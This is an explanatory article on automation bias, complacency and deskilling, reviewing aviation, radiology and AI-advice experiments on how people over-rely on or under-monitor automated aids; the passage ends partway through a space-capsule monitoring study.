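# Automation bias, complacency and deskilling: how people rely on automated systems, and what this does to safety

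## People supervising and using automated systems: the terms needed

Automation bias, complacency and deskilling are three problems in people's use of automated systems. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system when it is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Complacency means checking a system too little because it is usually right. Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. Pilots, control-room operators, doctors and programmers all face these problems. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have written about them since the 1970s. The problems affect safety because many automated systems keep a person involved partly to notice when the machine goes wrong.

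An automated aid is a system that alerts, advises or acts on a task for which a person remains responsible. One example is a program that marks anything suspicious on a breast scan before a radiologist opens it. The radiologist sees the scan with the marks on it and decides whether to call the patient back. A radiologist who is searching hard for one thing can overlook another in plain sight, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 article on breast imaging, suggests that software which highlights every anomaly could draw attention to what was overlooked. But some marks are wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 paper on scans of the brain's arteries, shows correct marks on aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst, and false marks on harmless variations in anatomy,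 such as an artery that splits in two and joins up again. To tell them apart, a radiologist has to study the artery as well as the mark.

### Supervising, and deciding with advice

The radiologist is deciding with advice. Researchers often model her situation as a judge with an adviser, where the AI offers an answer and the person weighs it before giving the final one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of studies on people and AI, describes this model.

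A pilot whose aircraft is on autopilot is supervising it. The autopilot holds height and heading, and the pilot is not asked for decisions but has to watch and step in if something goes wrong. On a clear night in December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were preparing to land at Miami when a landing-gear light failed to come on. They left the autopilot to hold the plane at 2,000 feet while the captain and first officer removed the light fitting to check the bulb and then struggled to put it back together. Meanwhile the autopilot disengaged and the plane began to sink in a slow spiral, which nobody in the cockpit noticed. An altitude alert chimed, but the crew still flew into the ground. They had stopped watching the autopilot, rather than followed bad advice from a machine. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper on the promises and problems of automatic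 cockpits, give the crash as an example of failure to monitor.

Wiener and Curry distinguish between automating control, which leaves the person to monitor the computer, and automating monitoring, where the computer monitors the person through alarms and warnings. A cockpit can have much of one and little of the other. A pilot may fly by hand with a great many alarms (Wiener and Curry report 455 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 747), or may let the computer fly and monitor it without the help of alarms.

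The same person can move between the roles. Suppose the hospital let the program clear every unmarked scan by itself and asked the radiologist only to monitor it. She would then be a supervisor for those scans. A pilot who hears a warning has to decide how to respond, and for that moment is using advice. The distinction is useful because people tend to make different errors in each role. A supervisor may not look at all, whereas someone using advice may look carefully and still give the advice too much weight.

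### Reliability, misses and false alarms

Suppose the program checks 1,000 scans, 10 of which show cancer. It marks 8 of those 10 and also marks 50 healthy scans.

| | Marked | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 |
| No cancer | 50 | 940 |

The 2 unmarked cancers are misses and the 50 marks on healthy scans are false alarms. Reliability, in its simplest sense, is the share of cases the aid gets right, here 948 out of 1,000, or 94.8%. This figure alone doesn't show whether an aid is useful, because a program that never marked anything would score 99% but find no cancers.

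The radiologist needs to know how far to believe the result in front of her. If the program marks a scan, the chance of cancer is 8 in 58, about 14%, so roughly six marks in seven are wrong. If it leaves the scan unmarked, the chance of cancer is 2 in 942, about 0.2%, so the absence of a mark is almost always correct. It would be odd to trust the two results equally.

Nor does the 14% belong to the program alone. It depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases examined. Let $p$ be the base rate, $h$ the share of cancers that the program marks, and $f$ the share of healthy scans that it marks by mistake. The share of marks that are right is then

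$$\frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, $h = 0.8$ and $f = 50/990$, this comes to 14%. If the same program is used in a clinic for women who have already found a lump, and 100 in every 1,000 scans there show a cancer, the share of correct marks rises to about 64%, with $h$ and $f$ unchanged.

A designer can usually reduce misses by lowering the threshold at which the program makes a mark, but this increases false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, observe that designers often make this trade-off without considering the base rate. When the condition is rare, nearly all the resulting alarms are false.

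People learn from such alarms, and sometimes learn the wrong thing. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, reprint a pilot's report on the ground proximity warning, a device that warns a crew to pull up when the aircraft seems too close to the ground. The pilot thought the device a great benefit, but added that "it only takes a few malfunctions" to make a pilot doubt it. Wiener and Curry describe a captain who got three justified ground proximity warnings on one approach but landed anyway, 61 knots above the proper speed, and ran off the end of the runway. They also describe the opposite error. As a DC-9 was about to lift off at Denver, its stall warning went off, although airspeed and attitude were normal. Both pilots had met false stall warnings before, but they believed this one, abandoned the takeoff and overran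 the runway.

The person who checks an aid also produces misses and false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, therefore treats checking as a problem in signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling a signal from noise. The central quantity for safety is the catch rate, the share of an aid's errors that the person supervising it detects in time. The program above made 52 errors. If the radiologist dismisses 45 of the 50 false marks and finds 1 of the 2 unmarked cancers, she has caught 46 of the 52, or 88%. This combined rate obscures her much lower catch rate for unmarked cancers, which is 50%.

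### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers distinguish trusting a machine from relying on it, though in everyday speech the two mean much the same. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the aid's output. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

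People's trust in a system often does not match their reliance on it. A radiologist may think poorly of a program that marks scans and still go along with its marks at the end of a long list, because she has no time to do otherwise. Or she may think highly of it and still examine every scan from scratch, because the hospital requires it. Lee and See include workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching a system on among the other things that affect reliance. Because trust is only one influence, a questionnaire about trust does not show whether people rely on a system when they should. Raees and Papangelis make this complaint about much of the research on AI advice.

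Over-reliance is accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. They also count handing over a task that the person should have kept as over-reliance.

Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which concerns teams that answer questions with AI help, people over-rely when they give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. If the radiologist passes a scan with one of the two unmarked cancers as healthy because it has no mark, she has over-relied under the broad definition. Under the narrow one, she has over-relied only if she would have found the cancer on her own. A figure for over-reliance therefore means little unless one knows whether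 it counts every error the person let through or only those the aid caused.

Experiments that use the narrow definition also have to establish what the person thought before receiving the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide in more than one step, which allows one answer before the advice and another after it. Without the earlier answer, agreement is hard to interpret. A radiologist who reports a cancer where the program put a mark may have followed the mark or seen the tumour herself.

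Both definitions concern single cases and their outcomes. Calibration is how well a person's trust or reliance matches the aid's real ability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's ability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add that trust should have resolution, meaning that it changes considerably when the system's ability does, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to a particular function at a particular time rather than to the machine as a whole.

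A user can know an aid's average reliability and still trust it too much or too little in a particular case. Suppose the program marks 95% of cancers in fatty breast tissue but only 65% in dense tissue, where tumours are harder to see. If the cancers divide equally between the two, its overall rate is 80%. A radiologist who assumes that rate for every scan will search the fatty scans harder than she needs to and the dense ones not hard enough. "Calibrated" is therefore best kept for trust or reliance that matches how reliable the aid is in the case at hand. This standard is demanding because she has to know where the program is weak as well as how often it fails.

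### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that the field still uses to describe how people deal with automation. Use is the operator's choice to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

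Lee and See describe misuse as inadvertent, although the word sounds like an accusation. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

Unlike the other three, abuse is committed by someone other than the operator. If a hospital buys the marking program and then doubles the number of scans a radiologist must read in a day, she will probably rely on the marks more than she should. Someone who looked only at her work would see misuse. Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which is a reason to ask who arranged the work before blaming the operator.

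### Where the subject came from

Research on these problems developed in aviation. In April 1976 NASA opened a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else who had seen a threat to flight safety, and it received 1,464 reports in three months. In their summary of the reports, Billings and colleagues identified growing automation as a source of human-factors problems whose dangers people might not fully understand. By 1980 Wiener and Curry could draw on accident and incident reports to list concerns that included unnoticed failures, unheeded alarms and fading manual skill. During the 1980s the discussion spread to process control, the running of plants such as refineries and power stations, where the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave the operator with a harder job. In the 1990s researchers studying cockpit decision aids named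 automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that researchers later documented the bias in the use of software that helps doctors decide. Complacency and automation bias had largely separate literatures until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), in which Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, research before language models dealt mainly with tasks that have a checkable answer, such as a diagnosis or a piece of code. People now also ask AI for advice about careers, relationships and moral choices, where there may be no agreed right answer, which makes it hard to say when they are relying on it too much.

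## Automation bias: following a wrong aid, or missing what it misses

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots and their computers, defined automation bias in 1996 as the tendency to use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, in this case relying on the machine's output instead of examining the evidence.

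Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it, as when a driver waits for her satnav to announce her exit, hears nothing, and drives past a large sign with her town's name on it. A commission error is following wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when the satnav directs her the wrong way up a one-way street and she turns in past the no-entry sign. Without the signs, the satnav would still have misled her, but she would not have shown any bias.

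### The first experiments

Unlike paper checklists, electronic ones can keep track of the items a crew has skipped, but Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned in *Electronic Checklists* that they might also create new problems. In their study, pilots flew a simulated emergency that called for shutting down an engine, and the electronic checklist recommended the wrong one, contradicting the instruments. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical article, reports that 75% of the pilots with the electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, against 25% of those with a traditional checklist. Because some pilots made this error without the electronic checklist, its effect is the difference of 50 percentage points, not the full 75%.

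Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials, through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The omission rate was 55%. The pilots also received a false alert of an engine fire, and every one of them shut the engine down. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) adds that they had been reminded of five other indicators of a fire. None of these indicated a fire, yet 67% of the pilots later recalled confirming evidence that had not been there. A pilot who sincerely reports having checked may therefore not have done so, which is a problem for accident investigators who rely on what crews say they saw. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omissions.

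But the 1998 experiment could not show how many of these failures a pilot would have missed anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared 80 students on a simple flight simulation, half with an automated aid and half without. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this line of research. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed others when gauges went into the red. The aid announced these events and gave directives for responding to them. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six more. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

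Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, so they caught 59%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six and caught 97%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though a perfectly reliable gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

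Over all 100 events in the 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, students with the aid gave more correct responses than students without it, 88.67 against 83.68. In the paper's summary, Skitka and colleagues write that people without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 that it did not. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much each kind of event matters. Someone who looked only at total accuracy would choose the aid and miss that it made people worse at catching its failures.

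Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues found a similar loss in breast screening in 2004. They assembled mammograms that included many cancers a marking program had missed, and compared readers who saw the program's output with readers who did not. Readers detected 46% of the unmarked cancers without the program and 21% with it. These cancers were difficult, since even the unaided readers missed more than half, but the absence of a mark reduced detections by more than half. A second reader who catches so few of the program's misses adds little protection against them.

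*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment on aircraft icing that found the same pattern of gains and losses. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots an aid that either only identified where the ice was or also recommended what to do about it. Both types of aid improved the pilots' decisions when they were right and worsened them when they were wrong, even though the handling of the aircraft revealed the error. Wrong aids worsened decisions more when they also recommended an action.

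### Measuring the bias

Comparing people with and without an aid works well for omission errors, because both groups can miss the same event. Commission errors are harder to measure this way, because someone without an aid cannot follow its advice. The average of 3.92 wrong directives that people followed in Skitka's experiment therefore has no baseline. The 1992 experiment had one only because pilots with a traditional checklist could also shut down the wrong engine.

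In their 2012 review of automation bias, Kate Goddard and colleagues used a measure that fits the narrow definition of over-reliance. It counts only cases in which someone judged correctly before seeing the advice and then changed their answer because of wrong advice.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts made 560 estimates with help from an AI. In 67 cases they adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times. Researchers usually report the harmful changes as a share of all aided estimates, which here is 38 out of 560, or about 7%.

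That 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, not the chance that an expert will give way to wrong advice. The 560 include cases where the AI was right and cases where the expert was already wrong, and in neither could bad advice overturn a good judgment. If the expert began right and the AI was wrong in, say, 100 of the 560, the chance of giving way in those cases would be 38%. A safety engineer who wants to know how often experts catch the AI's errors needs this second figure. Calculating it requires the number of cases in which wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgment, as well as the number in which it did.

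Asking people to answer before they see the advice also limits the measure, because it makes them examine the evidence themselves. Failing to do so is a large part of what Mosier and Skitka meant by automation bias. A radiologist who would normally glance at the aid's marks and move on has to read the scan first in such an experiment. The measure is therefore good at detecting people who abandon their own judgment, but it mostly misses those who would normally follow the aid without forming one.

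### Why people do it

One proposed cause is that people want to save effort. Psychologists describe people as "cognitive misers" who think no harder than a decision seems to require, and reading one message is less work than comparing four gauges. If this is right, the bias should shrink when the other evidence takes no effort to obtain. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined that a flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They chose between the two sources 18 times, each time knowing how reliable both were. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, almost an even split. The students generally followed whichever source was more reliable.

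Skitka concludes that people in the simulator failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and discounting them. This inference is reasonable, though the students in the scenarios knew exactly how reliable each source was, which a pilot seldom does. The average also combines two groups, one that leaned towards the computer and one that leaned towards the gauges. The simulator results give little sign that the aid saved effort. Students with the aid rated the task as difficult as the others did, reported trying as hard, and did no better at the joystick task, where any spare effort might have gone.

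Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station, suggested that some commission errors come from a preference for doing something over doing nothing. When the power station's computer recommended a shutdown and the gauges showed no problem, participants favoured the computer, with an average of 0.36. When the gauges showed a problem and the computer did not, they favoured the gauges by almost the same amount. Since automated aids usually recommend an action, this preference can look like a bias towards machines in an experiment. The preference cannot explain omission errors, where people do nothing.

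People may also follow an aid because they believe machines have better judgment than they do. In Skitka's simulator, students who thought the aid made their responses more accurate followed more wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.59. But she collected these opinions after the task, when students who had relied on the aid had a reason to say it helped. The students also underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought its directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and still followed most of the wrong ones.

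There is better evidence that people expect machines to perform well before using them. In a 2002 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, most participants predicted that an automated aid would do much better than a human one. Being told why the aid might err increased their trust in it, even after they learned that it had made twice as many errors as they had. Jovchevski and colleagues also report that Skitka and her co-workers reconciled explanations based on belief with those based on effort. Belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted who would comply with it when the contrary information was in plain view, but vigilance and effort mattered more when people had to look for that information.

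The remaining explanation is shared responsibility. People often try less hard in groups than they do alone, which is called social loafing, and they may treat an aid as a colleague who is keeping watch. Skitka found that students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors, 0.66, was the highest she reported. In another of her experiments, 48 pairs of students made as many errors as 48 students working alone. Loafing would explain this, but so might the 75 multiplication problems that each co-pilot had to work through at the same time. Among the professional pilots, those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more.

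All three causes may affect the same person, such as a tired radiologist who thinks highly of the program and regards it as a second reader. The evidence is strongest for effort, because the bias disappeared when Skitka made the contrary evidence easier to see. For belief and shared responsibility, she had mainly correlations, which cannot show whether the attitude led to the reliance or resulted from it.

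### Anchoring, confirmation bias and human advisers

Anchoring happens when the first figure people see pulls their later estimate toward it, even if the figure is irrelevant. A pathologist who sees the AI's "60%" and then settles on 55% may be anchored, and might have moved as far toward a number from any other source. Anchoring cannot explain omission errors, because the aid gives people nothing to anchor on. It also fits poorly with Rosbach's experiment, where the experts moved away from their own initial assessments, when anchoring on those assessments should have kept them close.

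Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) point out that it can lead people to over-rely on an AI that agrees with them and under-rely on one that would have corrected them. Automation bias can occur even when a person had no prior opinion or held the opposite one. The two biases can also combine. Once an alert has led a pilot to believe there is a fire, confirmation bias may lead the pilot to remember evidence for it, which would explain the remembered signs of a fire that never happened.

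Deference to a human adviser is the hardest behaviour to distinguish from automation bias because the two look the same. A junior doctor who accepts a consultant's mistaken diagnosis despite a contradictory test result makes the same error as one who accepts a program's. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep the advice constant and change only its supposed source. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) that did this. Players judged from a stranger's record whether the stranger would cooperate in a game, then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or an expert. Among players who had thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when an "AI" encouraged them to. The same encouragement from an "expert" had no significant effect.

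This evidence comes from one game among strangers, and people do defer to human experts in other settings. But the study has a control that the early experiments lacked. Skitka describes automation bias as unique to automated settings, but she compared an automated aid with no aid, not with a person who called out the same events and made the same mistakes. Her students might also have stopped watching the gauges if a person had been helping them. The early experiments show that an imperfect aid causes these errors, but not that it causes them because it is a machine.

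### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias by how people treat contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, people follow the aid, or rely on its lack of an alert, without checking evidence that was readily available. In strong automation bias, they pay attention to the evidence but follow the aid anyway. A driver who follows her satnav past a no-entry sign shows the weak form if she never saw the sign, and the strong form if she saw it, understood it and decided that the satnav must be right.

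As an example of weak bias, they cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017) in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. Wrong advice from the system increased commission errors by 65.8% on the simpler cases, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. Their examples of strong bias are the pathologists in Rosbach's study and the players in Klingbeil's, who formed their own judgments and then abandoned them.

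The distinction matters to them because they think the two forms involve different wrongs. Weak bias in high-stakes work is plausibly negligence, because the operator had the evidence within reach, had a professional duty to consult it, and exposed others to a risk that reasonable care would have avoided. They call strong bias epistemic deference rather than a failure to look, because the operator treats the machine's judgment as more credible than her own simply because it is the machine's. They object that she gives up her autonomy and fails in her duty to exercise human judgment. But they accept that following a system may be rational when it is much better than people at something people cannot verify.

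Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a user's self-confidence has no part in whether trust is calibrated. This is their answer to sceptics who doubt that strong bias exists, and who might say that the pathologists were unsure of their estimates and sensibly deferred to a system that had served them well. In their example, a loan officer is only mildly confident that an applicant is creditworthy. He accepts the AI's high-risk label because it has usually been right, even though he knows that its training data contains too few people with irregular incomes like hers. In their view, his low confidence does not excuse him for disregarding this gap in the data.

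The example is persuasive because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system. The account of Rosbach's experiment does not show that the pathologists had such a reason. They changed their minds 67 times, and 29 of those changes were improvements. An expert who could not tell in advance which changes would be improvements may have been unlucky rather than deferential. To show strong bias, an experiment has to establish both that people were wrong to follow the aid and what they knew when they did so.

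Manzey and colleagues came closer to this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults, and trained engineering students could check each diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. The computer logged which readings they opened. In the second experiment, 88 students worked with the aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The experimenters then stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Another had opened them all and could report that they contradicted the diagnosis, but had followed it anyway and could not clearly say why.

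The other four fit neither form well. They had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three remembered a normal value where the screen had shown a low one. Ordinary forgetting is unlikely to explain this, because only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had the same difficulty. The other four seem to have checked the readings without taking them in, a failure of attention that belongs with complacency. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed.

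The numbers are small, but they suggest that people rarely override evidence knowingly, at least when the contradiction is unambiguous. A manager who examined the log would find that these four students had done each step of the check as instructed, so they were not negligent in the sense of failing to look. They may have looked without paying attention, but a log of their actions would not reveal that.

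### Hard cases

Automation bias requires accessible contrary evidence. If a satnav sends a driver at night down a lane that floods in winter, and no sign warns her, she follows wrong advice but does not show automation bias, because she has nothing to check it against. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise proper to the role could recognise it as contradictory without unreasonable difficulty. Evidence somewhere in the system does not count if nobody had time to find it. They apply this test to reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds approving targets proposed by a system called Lavender. If the analysts could not reasonably have verified the targets in that time, Jovchevski and colleagues say, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system and not to automation bias.

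The philosophers' definition protects operators from blame for a situation that someone else arranged, but it makes the boundary of the concept uncertain. Romeo and Conti list workload, time pressure and the difficulty of verification among the factors that increase automation bias. Under the philosophers' definition, when these pressures become severe enough, the resulting error no longer counts as automation bias. A radiologist who accepts a false mark may be biased if she had ten minutes for the scan, but not if she had ten seconds. The definition doesn't set a cutoff between the two, so a hospital that reports a rate of automation bias should also report how long its readers had for each scan.

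A user can check an aid's advice fairly and still follow it when it is wrong. For example, a program marks a shadow on a scan, and the radiologist enlarges it, compares it with last year's scan, finds it ambiguous and recalls the patient, who turns out to be healthy. Her error does not show bias, because she used the mark as one piece of evidence among several, and the others did not contradict it. If she had first called the scan healthy, the measure of overturned judgments would still count her error, because it records only that a correct answer became a wrong one. Some of the 38 reversals among Rosbach's pathologists may have been errors of this kind.

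A driver who follows her satnav without checking the signs may still, by luck, turn into a street that is open to her. Mosier and Skitka's 1996 definition of automation bias covers her, because she has used the machine's output instead of looking. The 1998 paper by Mosier and colleagues defines automation bias as the omission and commission errors that result from doing so, and she has made no error. The earlier definition is better for safety purposes, because the habit is the same whether or not the satnav is right, and with a reliable aid it will usually turn out well.

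While an aid's diagnoses are correct, people who accept them without checking fully are still right, so only a record of what people look at can reveal this habit before it does harm. Manzey and colleagues kept such a record. While their aid was still giving correct diagnoses, students who had never seen it fail opened 92.0% of the readings they needed, compared with 97.4% for students who had seen it fail once. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

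## Complacency: how attention moves away from a reliable machine

Human-factors researchers use "complacency" more narrowly than most people do, to describe how a person monitors a machine. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found three features that definitions tend to share. A person is monitoring an automated system, she monitors it less than some standard requires, and the system performs worse as a result, usually because she misses a failure or notices it late. The crew at Miami, who stopped watching their autopilot, fit this description.

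Requiring a drop in performance makes complacency easy to observe, but it also makes complacency depend on luck. If the autopilot had held altitude that night, the crew would not have been complacent under this definition, even though they would have watched it just as little. For safety purposes, a more useful definition is monitoring or checking an automated system less than its failures and their consequences warrant. A missed failure is then evidence of complacency but not a requirement for it.

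The standard for adequate monitoring is harder to set. A control-room operator with forty gauges cannot watch them all, so someone has to specify how often she should check each one. Without that figure, people may conclude that she watched too little simply because she missed the failure.

### The charge that complacency is only a label

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an explanation built from everyday words for states of mind. They object that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure. An investigator who says a crew flew into the ground through complacency has renamed their failure to notice the descent without explaining it. They also argue that nobody can refute the model, because a crew is judged complacent whenever they miss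 a fault and not complacent whenever they catch one. Finally, they say that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant for. They want researchers to spend less effort inferring uncertain states of mind and more on describing how people perform.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure the criticized concepts and that a large body of experiments supports them. But they set out to defend trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around her), so complacency needs separate evidence.

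Dekker returned to the subject in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), where he criticizes, among others, the model in Parasuraman and Manzey's review. He describes that model as linking complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness. He regards such models as circular because they explain a pilot's loss of awareness by his complacency, when the evidence for his complacency is that he lost awareness. Dekker also worries that investigators and courts now accuse people of "losing situation awareness" as if that were an event that caused the accident. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue more broadly that their field treats people as components of work systems. Someone who thinks this way will naturally look for a faulty component after an accident, and can easily call the fault complacency.

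The charge of circularity is sound against an accident report that infers complacency from the accident. It is much weaker against an experiment that sets a standard for monitoring beforehand, then records separately how much each person monitors and whether they catch the failure. In such an experiment, someone could fall short of the standard and still catch the failure, or meet it and miss the failure. The first experiments on complacency recorded only whether people caught the failures.

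### Missing failures when there is other work to do

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. They tested 40 people on a PC-based flight simulation. In the main experiment, each person simultaneously tracked a target by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised an automated routine that monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the person then had to notice.

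The experiment had four 30-minute sessions. For some people, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at either a high or a low level. For the others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. A difference between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes. People whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability detected 82%.

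When Parasuraman and colleagues then gave people only the monitoring task, people detected nearly all the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or not. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people in the main experiment missed them because the tracking and fuel tasks took up their attention.

People in this experiment seem to have stopped watching the machine because its behaviour did not change, rather than because it was reliable. The group that detected 33% of malfunctions included people whose automation was constantly poor. A routine that is good for ten minutes and bad for the next ten keeps giving people reasons to check it, while people stop paying attention to one that always misses the same share of malfunctions.

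Automation in a real cockpit fails much less often than it did here. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once, either in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session or in the last ten. Among people who did a complex monitoring task along with other work, more caught the failure when it came early than when it came late. People who did only that monitoring task caught early and late failures equally well, which agrees with the 1993 result.

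Another group had only a simple monitoring task, and they too caught fewer of the late failures. They had no other task to distract them, so the cause was probably boredom. Psychologists have known since the studies of wartime radar operators that people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they do a dull monitoring task. Employers who respond to the 1993 result by giving monitoring staff no other tasks might therefore make them less distracted but more bored, and they could still miss failures.

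An earlier experiment had found very little evidence of complacency. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone had people do a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, with or without an aid that pointed out aircraft on conflicting courses. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. Overall, people with the aid detected the conflicts it missed about as well as people without it. The usual explanation is that they had only the traffic to attend to, like the people in the 1993 experiment who only monitored. The design may also have contributed to the null result, since two failures per person gave the experimenters few chances to detect a difference.

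### Where air traffic controllers looked

Imperfect automation can also worsen the performance of experienced professionals, not only of students with nothing at stake. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. An aid warned the controllers of conflicts, meaning that two aircraft were on course to come too close together. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it.

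Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often while they had the aid. The 1993 experiment lacked this kind of evidence. Recording eye movements measures monitoring separately from the miss, so researchers can observe that someone looked too little instead of only inferring it afterwards.

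This still does not show how much looking would have been enough. The aid was partly meant to free the controllers for other work, and a controller who never looked away from the radar would have gained nothing from it. Calling the controllers complacent requires knowing what they needed to look at and when.

### Checking a diagnosis in a space capsule

Manzey and colleagues supplied such a standard with their simulated life-support system, in which students could open readings to check an aid's diagnosis. The system kept the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity of a space capsule within limits. It could develop nine different faults, each with its own symptoms. When an alarm signalled a fault, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The readings were normally hidden. Clicking on a tank, valve or graph showed its values for ten seconds, and the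 computer recorded each click.

Before the experiment, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults required two readings and others three or four. The hardest required two readings and two interventions in the system to see how it responded. This let the researchers score how well a student checked the aid separately from whether the student caught its error. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

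In the first experiment, 56 engineering students in four groups of 14 worked through five blocks of 40 minutes. One group never had an aid, and the other three had one during the middle three blocks. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out the repair itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

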